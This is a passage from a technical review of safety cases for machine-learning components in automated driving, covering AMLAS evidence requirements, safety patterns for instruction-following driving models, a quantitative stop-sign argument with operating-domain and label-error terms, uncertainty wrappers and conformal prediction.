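8. Test results from people independent of the developers, reported separately for each important condition.
9. An analysis of the failures found in tests and of their causes.
10. Evidence that any runtime check works, that the car responds to it safely, and that the two together reduce the overall failure rate.
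11. Tests on the hardware that will go into the car, because a compressed version of the model may perform worse.
12. A plan for checking the assumptions while the car is in use, with someone responsible for acting on the results.
13. The known weaknesses of each item above, and the reasons why they do not undermine the claim.

Developers are most likely to neglect items 4 and 13. Both require them to write down why their own case might be wrong, which isn't part of the normal work of building a detector.

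### How much evidence is enough

The patterns do not define how much evidence is enough. Several claims in AMLAS require only that the data, the development of the model or the integration tests be "sufficient", and no stage sets a minimum number of tests. Borg and colleagues criticise standards for the same reason, because they leave each organisation to argue that its evidence is sufficient. Burton and Herd add that industry has not agreed on a sufficient set of methods.

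AMLAS uses justifications instead of numbers. Its patterns require the developer to explain, for example, why the internal test results are good enough or why a review was an adequate way to validate the requirements. Separate arguments at the assurance claim points have to establish confidence in the data and the training. The acceptable risk has to come from outside the method, and Hawkins and colleagues suggest three sources: the performance of an existing system, current standards, and the views of experts and users. They also want the testers' independence to be in proportion to how critical the model is.

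This is a reasonable division of labour, for much the same reasons that ISO/PAS 8800 sets no thresholds. But it moves the problem into the justifications, and a developer can write a weak justification as easily as a weak claim. SMIRK's accuracy requirement of 93% fits the pattern, but its justification is weak. Borg and colleagues took the number from the AMLAS guidance, where it appears in an example of how to word a requirement, and then validated it in a feasibility study and system tests. Such tests can show that the network reaches 93% and that the simulated car brakes in the chosen scenarios. They can't show that 93% is safe enough for a road, because nobody derived the figure from an acceptable risk.

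A sample-size rule would not have helped much. A team needs only 42 independent images with no misses to support a miss rate below 7% at 95% confidence. SMIRK's simulator can produce that many in a few seconds of driving, but they would be neither independent nor varied. Other researchers have proposed correcting a measured figure for such doubts about the data, which at least shows how large the doubts are.

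Paterson and colleagues acknowledge that the problem is not solved. Their open questions include how to define precise metrics for safety requirements and how to justify data requirements from a safety perspective. Until there are answers, the patterns are much more useful for finding what is missing from a case than for deciding whether a complete case is good enough.

### A driving model that takes instructions

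AMLAS is mainly for models that learn a defined task from labelled examples, and Paterson and colleagues say they are not primarily concerned with generative AI. Vision-language-action models are a newer kind of driving system. They take camera images and written instructions, such as a passenger's request to overtake, and produce driving actions and an explanation in words.

This creates a hazard that a limit on missed pedestrians does not cover. The car may detect everything around it correctly and still reverse into someone because a passenger told it to. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) proposes two new argument patterns for this problem, one to support the claim that the car rejects dangerous instructions and one to support the claim that it accepts adequate ones. Both patterns divide the claim by driving situation, such as crossing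 an intersection, changing lanes, making a U-turn or reversing, whereas AMLAS divides the work by stage of development. The division is necessary because whether an instruction is safe depends on the situation. An instruction to overtake, for example, may be fine on an empty road but deadly before a bend.

The hazard analysis also had to change. A conventional analysis lists what can go wrong, rates each event by severity, likelihood and controllability, and sets safety goals for the worst. Yu and colleagues add "safe events", which describe what should happen when the car follows a harmless instruction. Without them, a car that refused every instruction would pass. However, they do not rate the risk of safe events, which is a weakness. If a passenger sees a child run towards the road and tells the car to stop, a refusal could kill the child. Some failures to accept an instruction should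 therefore be listed as hazards.

Yu and colleagues tried the patterns on SimLingo, a camera-based driving model that runs in the CARLA driving simulator. The top claim is that SimLingo is sufficiently safe to use, and the claim's stated context includes the simulator. The goal of accepting safe instructions partly reflects the simulator's scoring, since the car has to reach its destination without collecting too many penalty points. The developer would need a different reason for that goal on a real road.

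The claim that SimLingo "is able to reject dangerous instructions" has no failure limit either. A developer could turn it into an uncertainty requirement by capping the share of dangerous instructions that the car follows. To support a cap of 1% at 95% confidence in a single driving situation, a team would need to test 299 independent dangerous instructions and see the car reject them all. Covering the nine situations in the SimLingo analysis would take 2,691. The sample would also have to represent what passengers say, including slang, half-finished sentences and deliberate tricks. Yu and colleagues leave ambiguous instructions, adversarial instructions and the handling of uncertainty to future work.

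## Stop-sign recognition: combining tests, scope, monitoring and label errors

AMLAS requires "sufficient" evidence without defining how much that is. Kläs and colleagues tie the word to two criteria for acceptable risk. In one branch of the assurance case, they argue that the developer has made the risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), and in another that the component meets a fixed numerical target.

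### Why a case needs both branches

A human forklift driver notices when a pedestrian has seen the truck and is giving way. If a robot carrying goods around a factory could do the same, it would not have to stop for everyone it meets. The dangerous error is to conclude that someone is giving way when they are not. The target might, for example, allow this error in one encounter in 10,000.

A team that has tried every affordable measure might get the error rate down to one in 1,000. The risk is then as low as reasonably practicable, but the robot should not be used because the error rate is ten times the target. Another team might meet the target with a rate of one in 12,000 and stop there, although a few more days of collecting images in poor light would halve the errors. Stopping there leaves people exposed to risk the team could easily have removed.

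ALARP is central to British safety law. *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, explains that an employer must adopt a safety measure unless the money, time or trouble it takes is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. A measure can therefore be compulsory even if it costs more than its benefit is worth. For example, spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending the same amount to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would not.

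HSE inspectors usually judge an employer's measures against established good practice. A new technology may have no established practice of its own, so the employer has to follow whatever practice does apply and then weigh each further measure against its cost. Weighing measures this way is difficult with machine learning because nobody can predict how many errors a given change in training will prevent. A team can instead monitor the results as it works. It could keep searching for better training settings as long as each round brings a worthwhile improvement, and record why it stopped.

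The two branches draw on different stages of development. Training a model and analysing its mistakes can support only the ALARP branch, because this work improves the model without soundly measuring its performance. The final test on unseen images supports only the target branch. Specification and operation contribute to both. Under this division, a team cannot offer good training habits as proof of a low failure rate.

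### Choosing the criterion behind the target

A fixed target also needs a criterion, and engineers commonly use one of three. Minimum endogenous mortality allows a technical system to add only slightly to the death rate that people already face, which leads to very strict targets. GAMAB (a French abbreviation) compares a new system with existing ones, so it is hard to apply to the factory robot, since no earlier machine does the same job. Positive risk balance compares the system with the people it replaces. According to *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025), it requires an automated vehicle to cause fewer injuries and deaths than a state-of-the-art vehicle with a human driver.

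*A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) finds that two regulations on automated driving, UN Regulation No. 157 and the EU's Regulation 2022/1426, use human driving performance as the baseline but leave unclear how to deal with anything beyond net accident statistics. This matters because a car could cause fewer deaths overall than human drivers do and still be more dangerous to cyclists.

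*State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) notes that UL 4600 and the British specification PAS 1881 also refer to ALARP. In April 2025, ISO replaced its earlier report on the safety of automated driving with a technical specification, ISO/TS 5083 (ISO, 2025). The table of contents published by DIN lists the selection of a risk acceptance criterion and a quantitative risk balance under "example solution", so the choice apparently remains with the developer.

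Once the developer has chosen, a fault tree or similar analysis can turn the system's target into one for the component, as in the aircraft example. Kläs and colleagues take the component's target as given and work out what evidence would show that the component meets it.

### Tests and the operating domain

The example is the stop-sign component described earlier, which is allowed to miss a sign without a warning in at most 0.002 of cases, at 99.99% confidence. The argument combines several quantities, so short symbols are useful.

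| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| u | Probability of missing a stop sign without a warning | Must not exceed 0.002 |
| t | Upper bound on the miss rate, from the test | To be limited |
| o | Probability of use outside the operating domain | 0.0005 |
| d | Lower bound on the share of misses that a runtime check flags | 0.30 |
| s | Share of use outside the domain that the system detects | 0.495 |
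| w | Share of wrong labels | 0.001 |

If the car never left its operating domain and the test data were perfect, the test would settle the matter:

u ≤ t

The bound t would have to be 0.002 or less, which is the earlier limit of fewer than 149 misses in 100,000 images.

But the operating domain in the example is public streets in Germany, and cars cross borders. Germany could also redesign its stop signs, and the buildings and vehicles around them change over the years. The law of total probability splits the misses into those inside and those outside the domain:

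u = P(miss | inside) · (1 − o) + P(miss | outside) · o

The test limits the first conditional probability to t. No test can limit the second, because there are infinitely many possible inputs outside the domain and no way to draw a representative sample of them. Kläs and colleagues therefore assume the worst, that the component misses every stop sign outside its domain:

u ≤ t(1 − o) + o

For u to stay within 0.002, the test has to show that

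t ≤ (0.002 − 0.0005) / (1 − 0.0005) = 0.0015.

In a test of 100,000 images, this lowers the acceptable number of misses to about 106. In the example, only one image in 2,000 comes from outside the domain, but these images take up a quarter of the permitted failures.

The worst-case assumption is pessimistic for French stop signs, which look much like German ones. A team could collect French images and measure the miss rate, but it would then be extending the operating domain to France and would need all the evidence that requires.

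Kläs and colleagues treat o as growing over time and estimate it for a particular date from past vehicle locations, recorded images and the rate at which traffic signs have changed. The argument therefore holds only for a limited time. If o started at 0.0005 in the first year and rose by 0.0005 a year, the highest acceptable t would fall to 0.0010 in the second year and to zero in the fourth, when no test result could support the claim.

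The estimate of o also has to account for how common stop signs are abroad, because o is a share of the images that contain stop signs, while location data show how far cars drive there. If a fleet covers 0.1% of its distance in a country with ten times as many stop signs per kilometre, about 1% of its stop-sign images come from there.

### Credit for warnings in operation

Misses with a warning do not count against the target. A runtime check such as an uncertainty wrapper, which estimates how uncertain each output is, can supply the warnings, and the argument may then subtract the misses that it flags:

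u ≤ t(1 − o − d) + o

For d, the team takes a representative sample of misses and counts how many the check flags. In the example, a miss rate of about 0.002 yields roughly 200 misses in 100,000 images, and the check flags 85 of them. That is 42.5%, but the team has to use a lower bound, just as it uses an upper bound for the miss rate. At 99.99% confidence the lower bound is 0.30. The limit on the test result then rises to

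t ≤ (0.002 − 0.0005) / (1 − 0.0005 − 0.30) = 0.0021.

The system can also detect some of its use outside the domain. A satellite positioning receiver (GPS) is enough to establish that the car has left Germany. Kläs and colleagues assume that half of all out-of-domain use takes place abroad and that the GPS check catches 99% of it, so s = 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495. Only the undetected remainder counts:

u ≤ t(1 − o − d) + o(1 − s)

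This gives

t ≤ (0.002 − 0.0005 × 0.505) / 0.6995 = 0.0025.

The gain looks small because only one stop-sign image in 4,000 in the example comes from abroad. If 1% of the images came from abroad, then without the GPS check o would be five times the whole target, and the claim would fail whatever the test result. With the check, the undetected foreign images would amount to 0.0001, and the limit on t would be 0.0024 instead of 0.0025. The check can therefore offset almost all the effect of this forty-fold increase in foreign driving, provided the car responds safely when the check raises an alarm.

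### Wrong labels

All of these figures depend on correct labels. Kläs and colleagues considered leaving label errors to the ALARP branch, where the developer would argue that the labels are as good as reasonably practicable. They rejected this because, in their experience, making the errors negligible would usually cost far more than is reasonable. The sum therefore has to include the remaining errors.

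A wrong label can hide a miss. The probability of a miss splits into the misses that the test records and those it does not:

P(miss) = P(miss, recorded) + P(miss, not recorded) ≤ t + w

The test can overlook a miss only where a label is wrong, so the last term cannot exceed w. The component may do worse on wrongly labelled images, because an image that confuses a labeller is often hard for a network too. The bound therefore treats every wrong label as a hidden miss. Kläs and colleagues replace t with t + w in each formula, which lowers every limit by 0.001.

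| What the argument includes | Highest t with perfect labels | Misses allowed in 100,000 images | Highest t with w = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test only | 0.0020 | 148 | 0.0010 |
| Use outside the domain | 0.0015 | about 106 | 0.0005 |
| Warnings about misses | 0.0021 | about 161 | 0.0011 |
| Detection of use outside the domain | 0.0025 | about 192 | 0.0015 |

When label errors are included, the test alone has to show fewer than 64 misses instead of 149. In the strictest row, 0.0005, the team can accept only about 25 misses. The complete sum in the last row gives a limit of 0.0015, which is stricter than the 0.002 a developer would use if they counted only test misses, because the runtime checks in this example do not quite make up for the two problems that a simple test leaves out.

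A poster on the same work uses a safer formula. Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *An Assurance Case Pattern to Argue Quantitative Safety Targets for AI Components*, add the label errors as a separate term:

u ≤ t(1 − o − d) + o(1 − s) + w(1 − o)

The paper's version gives credit for runtime warnings on hidden misses as well as recorded ones. The poster's version gives credit only for warnings on recorded misses, which lowers the last two limits in the table to 0.0007 and 0.0011. These stricter figures are easier to defend because the team measured the check's success on recorded misses, and nothing shows that it works equally well on the confusing images that people label wrongly.

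It also matters which label errors the team counts. The test uses only images labelled as stop signs. If a labeller mistakes another sign for a stop sign, the component's correct answer counts as a miss and the result is too pessimistic. If a labeller overlooks a stop sign, the image never enters the test, so a miss on it isn't counted. The formula remains valid if w is the share of real stop signs without the right label, but the team can measure that share only by searching the images it left out. Using another detector to find the candidates would not be enough, since different networks tend to fail on the same images.

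Published checks suggest that 0.001 is plausible for signs given the wrong class but far too low for signs that nobody labelled. *Benchmarking Nighttime Traffic Sign Recognition with Illumination-Adaptive Detection and Semantic Attribute Reasoning* (2025) describes a dataset of Indian traffic signs in which a second check found that labellers had missed 3.12% of signs and given 0.47% the wrong class. Each figure exceeds the whole target of 0.002 (0.2%). The team added the missing signs, and a third check of the classes found no remaining errors.

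*Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2026) relabelled four widely used image collections, with at least 11 people judging each object. In Cityscapes, a German dataset of street scenes, only 0.1% of the original labels had the wrong class. Missing objects amounted to 3.6% of the original labels, even counting only objects at least 40 pixels tall that most annotators agreed on. That figure does not apply directly to stop signs, because cars and pedestrians in a crowded street are easier to overlook than a stop sign at an intersection. Even so, a team that assumes a label error rate of 0.001 needs evidence from its own data.

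Kläs and colleagues suggest estimating w from the agreement between several labellers, but this works poorly for signs that everyone overlooks. After Penquitt and colleagues relabelled the Cityscapes validation images, experts who searched them still found 3.8% of objects missing. A more reliable method is to take signs whose positions are known from another source, such as road authority records, and check whether the dataset has labels for them. To support a value of 0.001 for w at 99.99% confidence, the team would need to check 9,206 randomly chosen signs and find every one correctly labelled.

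Correcting labels can help more than improving the network. In the strictest row of the table, halving w to 0.0005 would double the acceptable t, from 0.0005 to 0.0010. In *Operationalizing Assurance Cases for Data Scientists*, Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023) divide this work between the two branches. A program flags labels that are probably wrong, people check and correct them, and the record of this supports the ALARP branch. The team then estimates how many errors remain and uses that number in the target branch. The team cannot use the program's count as this estimate, because Penquitt and colleagues found that automatic methods that work well on artificial label errors have difficulty finding real ones.

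### One sub-claim for each term

The formulas determine what the target branch must contain. Each number in them needs a sub-claim that it is dependable, and some sub-claims have no associated number.

| Sub-claim | Term | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The component's target follows from the system's target | 0.002 and 99.99% | Hazard analysis and fault tree |
| The team ran and analysed the test correctly | t | Test report and calculation of the bound |
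| The operating domain is well defined, and the estimate of use outside it is dependable | o | Domain description, fleet data, history of sign changes, expert estimates |
| The estimated share of flagged misses is dependable | d | Count of flagged misses in a representative sample |
| The estimated share of detected out-of-domain use is dependable | s | Trials of the GPS check and data on where cars drive |
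| The estimated share of wrong labels is dependable | w | Repeated labelling and searches for overlooked signs |
| The developers did not use the test images to build the component | None | Records of who had access to the images |
| The test images represent the operating domain | None | Record of how the team sampled them |

An assessor can use the table to see how much each uncertainty matters. An error in o or w changes u by almost the same amount. An error in d matters less, because d only scales t. If the true share of flagged misses were 0.20 instead of 0.30, a component exactly at the limit of 0.0021 would have a u of about 0.0022, 11% over the target. If o were 0.0015 instead of 0.0005, the same component would have a u of about 0.0030.

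### Where the sum is weak

The bounds on t and d each have a 0.01% chance of being wrong, so the guaranteed confidence that both hold is 99.98%, not 99.99%. The team can reach 99.99% for the pair by calculating each bound at 99.995%, which allows two or three fewer misses in 100,000 images.

The expert estimates are a more serious problem. Kläs and colleagues accept that statistics alone can rarely supply o, and want the experts to be pessimistic enough to match the stated confidence level. But nobody can check whether an expert who claims to be 99.99% sure is right that often, because the check would need tens of thousands of similar estimates. If the experts' claim that o is no higher than 0.0005 deserves only 99% confidence, then confidence in the whole sum is below 99%, however many images the team tests. It would be more honest to report the statistical confidence separately and show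 how u changes when o is two or three times the estimate.

The formula for runtime warnings also contains a small algebraic slip. Inside the operating domain, the probability of a flagged miss is t(1 − o)d, but the formula subtracts td. The correct version, with label errors left out, is

u ≤ t(1 − o)(1 − d) + o(1 − s).

The original subtracts too much, which makes the component look slightly safer than it is. The difference is t · o · d, or about 3 in 10 million with the values in the example, and none of the limits changes at four decimal places. The correct version is still preferable because it does not need the condition that Kläs and colleagues have to add, that d does not exceed 1 − o.

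A better network also makes the runtime check harder to evaluate, because there are fewer misses to test it on. Suppose an improved network misses only 40 signs in 100,000 and the check flags 17 of them, again 42.5%. The lower bound on d falls from 0.30 to 0.17, although the check is as good as before. With five misses, two of them flagged, the bound would be 0.003, which gives the check practically no credit. This matters little if the low miss rate meets the target without that credit. A team that needs the credit has to collect more misses from ordinary driving. Darkening or blurring images could produce misses faster, but these misses are not a representative sample and might be unusually easy to flag.

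The worked example itself fails for a related reason. Its value of d comes from about 200 misses in 100,000 images, which put the upper bound on the miss rate at 0.0026. This exceeds even the loosest limit, 0.0025, so the component whose misses supply the evidence for the warnings would not pass. With 150 misses and the same share flagged, the bound would be about 0.0020, and the component would pass if the labels were perfect.

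The sum does not include false alarms. A runtime check that flagged every image would have a d of 1 and satisfy any target, but the car would slow down at every intersection. The developer therefore needs a separate limit on false alarms, which the ALARP branch does not replace because it concerns only reducing risk.

The most important missing term is one that accounts for unrepresentative test images. Kläs and colleagues work through label errors as one example of poor data and leave biased samples for later. A biased sample can be just as damaging, because the measured miss rate depends on the share of difficult images, as the low-sun and dusk examples showed.

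Goldman and Tsotsos (2024), in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*, doubt that this can be fixed. They point out that teams typically decide how many images of each kind they want, then gather whichever ones are convenient. Pollsters call this quota sampling, and it has a poor record of representing characteristics that the quotas don't control. Gathering more images this way would tighten the binomial bound without making it valid.

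They do allow that a random sample is sometimes possible. A hospital that keeps every X-ray it takes in a year can test on all of them, if it is reasonable to assume that next year's will be similar. The result applies only to that hospital. A car maker is in a comparable position if its customers' cars record what their cameras see, because it can draw images at random from real journeys. The sample would represent that fleet in that year. To apply the result to a new model with different buyers, the developer would have to argue that they drive on similar roads. The objection by Goldman and Tsotsos is much harder to answer for a dataset assembled from public sources.

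### Why advanced out-of-domain detectors stay out of the sum

The GPS check can detect that the car is in France, but not that a German town has put up stop signs of a new design. More advanced detectors, such as SMIRK's safety cage, look for images unlike the training data (out-of-distribution detection). Kläs and colleagues recommend such detectors as a last line of defence but don't include their effect in the sum.

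A team can count how often an out-of-domain detector raises false alarms on images from inside the domain. It cannot measure what share of out-of-domain images the detector catches, because a representative sample would have to include signs that nobody has designed yet. A GPS check doesn't have this problem, because the team can work out where cars go and how often the receiver fails.

Suppose a detector recognises 99% of Chinese traffic signs as unfamiliar but only 20% of slightly modified German ones. In a test with nine Chinese signs for every modified German one, it detects 91% of the unfamiliar signs. With the proportions reversed, it detects 28%. Both figures are correct for their test, but neither predicts how the detector will perform on the road. The review *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) confirms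 that measured performance depends heavily on the chosen examples. Inputs that closely resemble familiar ones, such as the redesigned stop sign, remain the hardest to detect.

Theory gives only limited help. Fang, Li and Liu (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, proved that in some settings no algorithm can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs reliably from familiar ones alone, though they note that some of the conditions behind these results may not hold in practice. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, showed that learning can be impossible even when no input could be both familiar and unfamiliar. They also found conditions that make it possible, such as a minimum distance between every familiar and every unfamiliar input. If the familiar inputs also lie within a limited range, a team can calculate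 in advance how many examples it needs. To use this result, a developer would have to show that any future stop sign will differ from today's by at least that distance, which no one can promise.

The exclusion makes little difference in the stop-sign example. If the team could claim that an advanced detector catches 90% of the out-of-domain use that the GPS check cannot detect, the limit on t with perfect labels would rise from 0.0025 to 0.0028. The exclusion matters more for a component whose surroundings change quickly, because undetected use outside the domain would take up more of the target. Its developer might be tempted to use a detection rate from a published benchmark, but that rate depends on the chosen examples.

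The developer can still argue in the ALARP branch that the detector is a worthwhile precaution at a reasonable cost. Its false alarm rate and a comparison with rival detectors are relevant evidence.

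## Uncertainty wrappers: showing that a runtime estimate can be trusted

In the stop-sign argument, a team can claim credit for misses that a runtime check flags, and it can support that claim by counting flags. To choose between braking now and waiting for the next image, a car needs an uncertainty estimate for the current output, such as "at most a 2% chance that this is wrong". The developer then has to show that such estimates are not too low.

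Annex C.2 of DIN SPEC 92005 illustrates uncertainty wrappers with traffic-sign recognition. A neural network decides which sign an image shows, and the wrapper, a separate model around the network, estimates how likely that answer is to be wrong. Fraunhofer IESE presents wrappers as one way to meet the specification's requirements. Its researchers developed the method and ran the main studies of it, so those studies are not independent.

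### From an image to a leaf

The wrapper is built around Kläs's three layers of uncertainty (model fit, data quality and scope compliance). Testing the network on unseen images gives a single error rate, which is too high for a clear day and too low for fog, so the wrapper has to estimate how errors vary with the condition of the image. It also has to estimate how likely the car is to be outside the operating domain.

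Kläs argues against leaving the uncertainty estimate to the network. Training tends to eliminate information about an image's low resolution, because it does not help the network decide which sign the image shows. But low resolution is a good predictor of errors, so a wrapper can use it, along with readings that the network never receives, such as those from a rain sensor.

Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023), in *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, consider nine defects: rain, darkness, haze, natural and artificial backlight, dirt on the sign, dirt on the lens, a steamed-up lens and motion blur. A decision tree sorts images by these defects. Each branching point compares one defect with a fixed value, such as a certain intensity of rain, so that each leaf groups images taken in similar conditions. A domain expert can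 read the tree and object to a split that makes no sense.

The team needs two datasets for this. The first determines where the tree splits, so it should contain plenty of bad conditions. Groß and colleagues added each defect to their images at low, medium and high intensity. The second, the calibration set, determines the error rate in each leaf, so it has to represent the operating domain. Groß and colleagues drew this set from 2.7 million realistic situations based on German weather records and street locations. Using one dataset for both steps would produce overconfident estimates, because the tree-building algorithm looks for groups with unusually low error rates, and some of those rates are low only by chance.

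### From a leaf to an estimate

Suppose one leaf contains images taken in daylight and rain through a clean lens. The network gets 10 of the leaf's 2,000 calibration images wrong, an error rate of 0.5%. From this, the wrapper calculates a one-sided binomial upper bound of 1.2% at a confidence level of 99.9%. It uses that bound as the uncertainty estimate for every image that falls into this leaf on the road. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates for AI* (Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs, 2022) calls an upper bound of this kind a "dependable" estimate.

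With one error in 200 images, the error rate would be the same but the bound would be 4.5%. Groß and colleagues cut the tree back until every leaf had at least 200 calibration images. Even with no errors, a leaf of that size has a bound of 3.4%, so a finely divided tree needs a lot of data to give low bounds.

The wrapper then adds the probability that the car is outside its operating domain, with the same worst-case assumption as in the stop-sign sum. If that probability is 0.1%, the estimate for the rain leaf rises from 1.2% to 1.3%. If GPS places the car in France, the estimate is 100%, however clear the image is. In *Managing Uncertainty for Data-Driven Components*, Kläs and Jöckel give an example in which a network reports a speed limit of 50 in three situations, and the wrapper's bounds are 100%, 0.2% and 1.7%, at 99.99% confidence.

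### The threshold at which the system acts

Each leaf of a tree gives a single quality estimate, so a threshold divides the leaves into those the car relies on and those it does not. With a threshold of 2%, the car would act on the output from the leaf above. If that leaf had only 200 images and a bound of 4.5%, the car would slow down.

The uncertainty estimate can jump at the boundary between two leaves. In an example from Gerber and colleagues, the estimate for a pedestrian detector is 16% at a distance of 11.450 metres and 43% at 11.451 metres. Both figures can be valid averages for their leaves. But with a threshold of 30%, a difference of one millimetre would determine whether the car slows down, and small errors in the measured distance could make it switch back and forth.

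Several levels of response make such jumps less abrupt. *Uncertainty-Aware Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes a racing car that reduces its throttle in tiers as uncertainty rises, for instance when cones have fallen over or visibility is poor. The car measures uncertainty by entropy, which is high when the network spreads probability over many answers. An assessor cannot tell from the tier alone how often the network is wrong, because entropy is not an error rate.

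A threshold also treats each image separately, although danger often develops over a sequence of decisions. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) calculates confidence intervals for a perception component's error rates and uses them to track which states the system might be in. A "shield" then blocks actions that could make the system too unsafe over a set number of steps. The shield improved safety over existing methods in four case studies. The safety guarantee applies only if the true error rates lie inside the intervals. A wrapper's bounds, like these intervals, need support from representative data.

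*Synergistic Simplex* (2026) argues that uncertainty estimates can flag unreliable outputs but provide no deterministic guarantee of safety. It proposes pairing the learned component with a second, verifiable layer. This is a good reason to use a verifiable backup where one exists. But a requirement that limits a probability does not need a deterministic guarantee, and few tasks that need a neural network have a fully verifiable substitute.

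### Studies of wrappers from 2021 to 2023

The studies score estimates with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the estimated probability of error and the result, where an error counts as 1 and a correct output as 0. If the estimate is 10%, the squared difference is 0.01 when the output is correct and 0.81 when it is wrong, so lower scores are better. Part of the score measures calibration, and the portion of that part due to overconfidence matters most for safety.

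Wrappers were first compared with the learned component's own estimates. According to Gerber and colleagues, Jöckel and Kläs (2021) benchmarked wrappers against deep ensembles and found the wrappers most useful under poor conditions, such as limited training data. Networks have since improved. *Uncertainty-Aware Autonomous Vehicles* reports that a newer type of network was much better calibrated than both a standard network and a Bayesian one. However, even a well-calibrated network has no upper bound on its error rate until a team counts its errors on new data.

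Gerber and colleagues tried five methods to smooth the jumps in estimated uncertainty between a decision tree's leaves, using a pedestrian detector in the CARLA simulator. Random forests, which average many trees, had a Brier score of 0.119, slightly better than the single tree's 0.122. The other four methods scored worse, between 0.136 and 0.163. Gerber and colleagues reported overconfidence of at least 0.059 for all five methods, compared with 0.0000007 for the single tree.

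That gap is probably largely an artefact. A calibration check needs groups of outputs, but smooth methods give almost every output its own uncertainty estimate. If outputs are grouped by exact estimate, many groups contain a single output with an error rate of 0% or 100%, so almost any estimate looks badly calibrated. The "soft" trees fit this explanation, because nearly all of their Brier score appears as poor calibration. A better argument for using the single tree in an assurance case is that each leaf is a fixed group whose errors a team can count, whereas a weighted average of several leaves does not correspond to any such group.

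Groß and colleagues then looked at sequences of images. A car's camera captures a sign many times as the car approaches, and a majority vote over ten images cut the network's average error rate from 7.89% to 5.57%. Estimating the uncertainty of the vote is difficult. Multiplying the separate estimates would turn ten images with 10% uncertainty each into an uncertainty of one in 10 billion, which is far too low if the same dirt on the lens affects all ten. The time-series wrapper instead gives the tree extra factors, including the share of past answers that agree with the vote and the accumulated certainty behind them.

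| Method | Brier score | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|
| Each image separately | 0.0661 | 0.000007 |
| Vote, with the estimate for the latest image | 0.0498 | 0.000039 |
| Vote, with all estimates multiplied | 0.0490 | 0.0056 |
| Vote, with the highest estimate | 0.0588 | 0.0000005 |
| Vote, with the lowest estimate | 0.0481 | 0.00018 |
| Vote, with the time-series wrapper | 0.0356 | 0 |

Multiplying the estimates gives a better Brier score than using the latest estimate, but it is more than 100 times as overconfident. The time-series wrapper does best on both measures. It gave its lowest uncertainty estimate, 0.72% at a stated confidence of 99.9%, to 65.9% of cases.

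The stated confidence assumes independent images, but the calibration images were not independent. The team took 392 approaches to a sign, made 28 versions of each with different weather and defects, and drew ten images from each version, for a total of 109,760. If errors depended only on the approach, the set would amount to 392 trials, and even with no errors the bound would be 1.7%, more than twice the stated figure. The effective number of trials lies somewhere between 392 and 109,760. The test found no overconfidence, which is reassuring, but the test images came from another 392 approaches with the same structure.

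### Blood cells and the cost of dependent data

*Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) shows the same problem more clearly. The researchers put wrappers around four small networks that classify blood cells from laser measurements. Their data were samples from 100 healthy donors, each with about 65,000 measured events, nearly all of them cells or particles. They used 33 samples for training, 33 for calibration and 34 for testing, and set the confidence level at 99%.

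Doctors need the proportion of each cell type, so the team used the uncertainty estimates for single cells to calculate a range for that proportion. Suppose a network identifies 20,000 of 65,000 cells as lymphocytes, a type of white blood cell, with an uncertainty of 1% each, and rejects the other 45,000 with an uncertainty of 0.5% each. The lower end is 20,000 × 0.99 = 19,800 and the upper end is 20,000 + 45,000 × 0.005 = 20,225, so the proportion lies between 30.5% and 31.1%.

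Wide ranges helped the team find suspicious results. In one sample, the network was right and the human labels were wrong. In another, two cell populations overlapped so much that only a new blood sample or different markers could have separated them. For natural killer cells, the hardest of the four types, the Brier score fell from 0.0051 to 0.0043 when the wrapper also accounted for how densely and uniformly the cells clustered in the sample.

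In some samples, though, the true proportion lay outside the range. Jöckel and colleagues suggest that this may be because cells from the same person are not independent. The calibration set had almost 2.3 million events but only 33 donors. The network might fail on people with some unusual trait. If none of the 33 donors had that trait, a developer could conclude with 99% confidence only that at most 13% of people have it. More cells from the same donors would not lower that figure. A developer should therefore report the number of donors, signs or journeys behind each bound as well as the number of data points.

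### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction also gives a statistical guarantee for any model, but its guarantee is that the set of answers it outputs will contain the true one at a chosen rate. Vladimir Vovk and collaborators pioneered it in the 1990s, and *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) reports that interest has grown rapidly in the past ten years or so.

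In the common version, a team takes 999 calibration images and scores each one, for example as one minus the probability that the network assigns to the correct sign. To get sets that contain the right sign 99% of the time, the team sorts the scores and takes the 990th smallest, using 99% of 1,000 rather than of 999. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) explains that this correction for the finite size of the calibration set produces the standard guarantee. If the 990th score is 0.97, the set for a new image includes every sign to which the network gives a probability of at least 3%. When the network gives 90% to "stop", 6% to "no entry" and less than 3% to everything else, the set is "stop" and "no entry".

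*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) emphasises that the method makes minimal assumptions about the data and none about the model. The main assumption is exchangeability, which means that the calibration images and the new image are as likely to occur in one order as in any other. Independent images from the same source meet this condition, but a sequence with ten consecutive images of each sign followed by an image of a new sign does not.

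The guarantee is limited for safety purposes because it is an average over all inputs, as *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) points out. For example, sets that contain the right sign in 99.9% of clear images and 90.9% of foggy ones satisfy a 99% guarantee if a tenth of the images are foggy. A wrapper whose tree splits on fog gives a separate bound for foggy images.

The conformal guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 99 calibration images and a target of 95%, there is a 44% chance that the finished system's true rate is below 95%, and a 2.5% chance that it is below 90%. A wrapper's confidence level explicitly limits the chance of such a shortfall. A team can add a similar confidence level to conformal prediction by choosing a higher cut-off, which makes the prediction sets larger.

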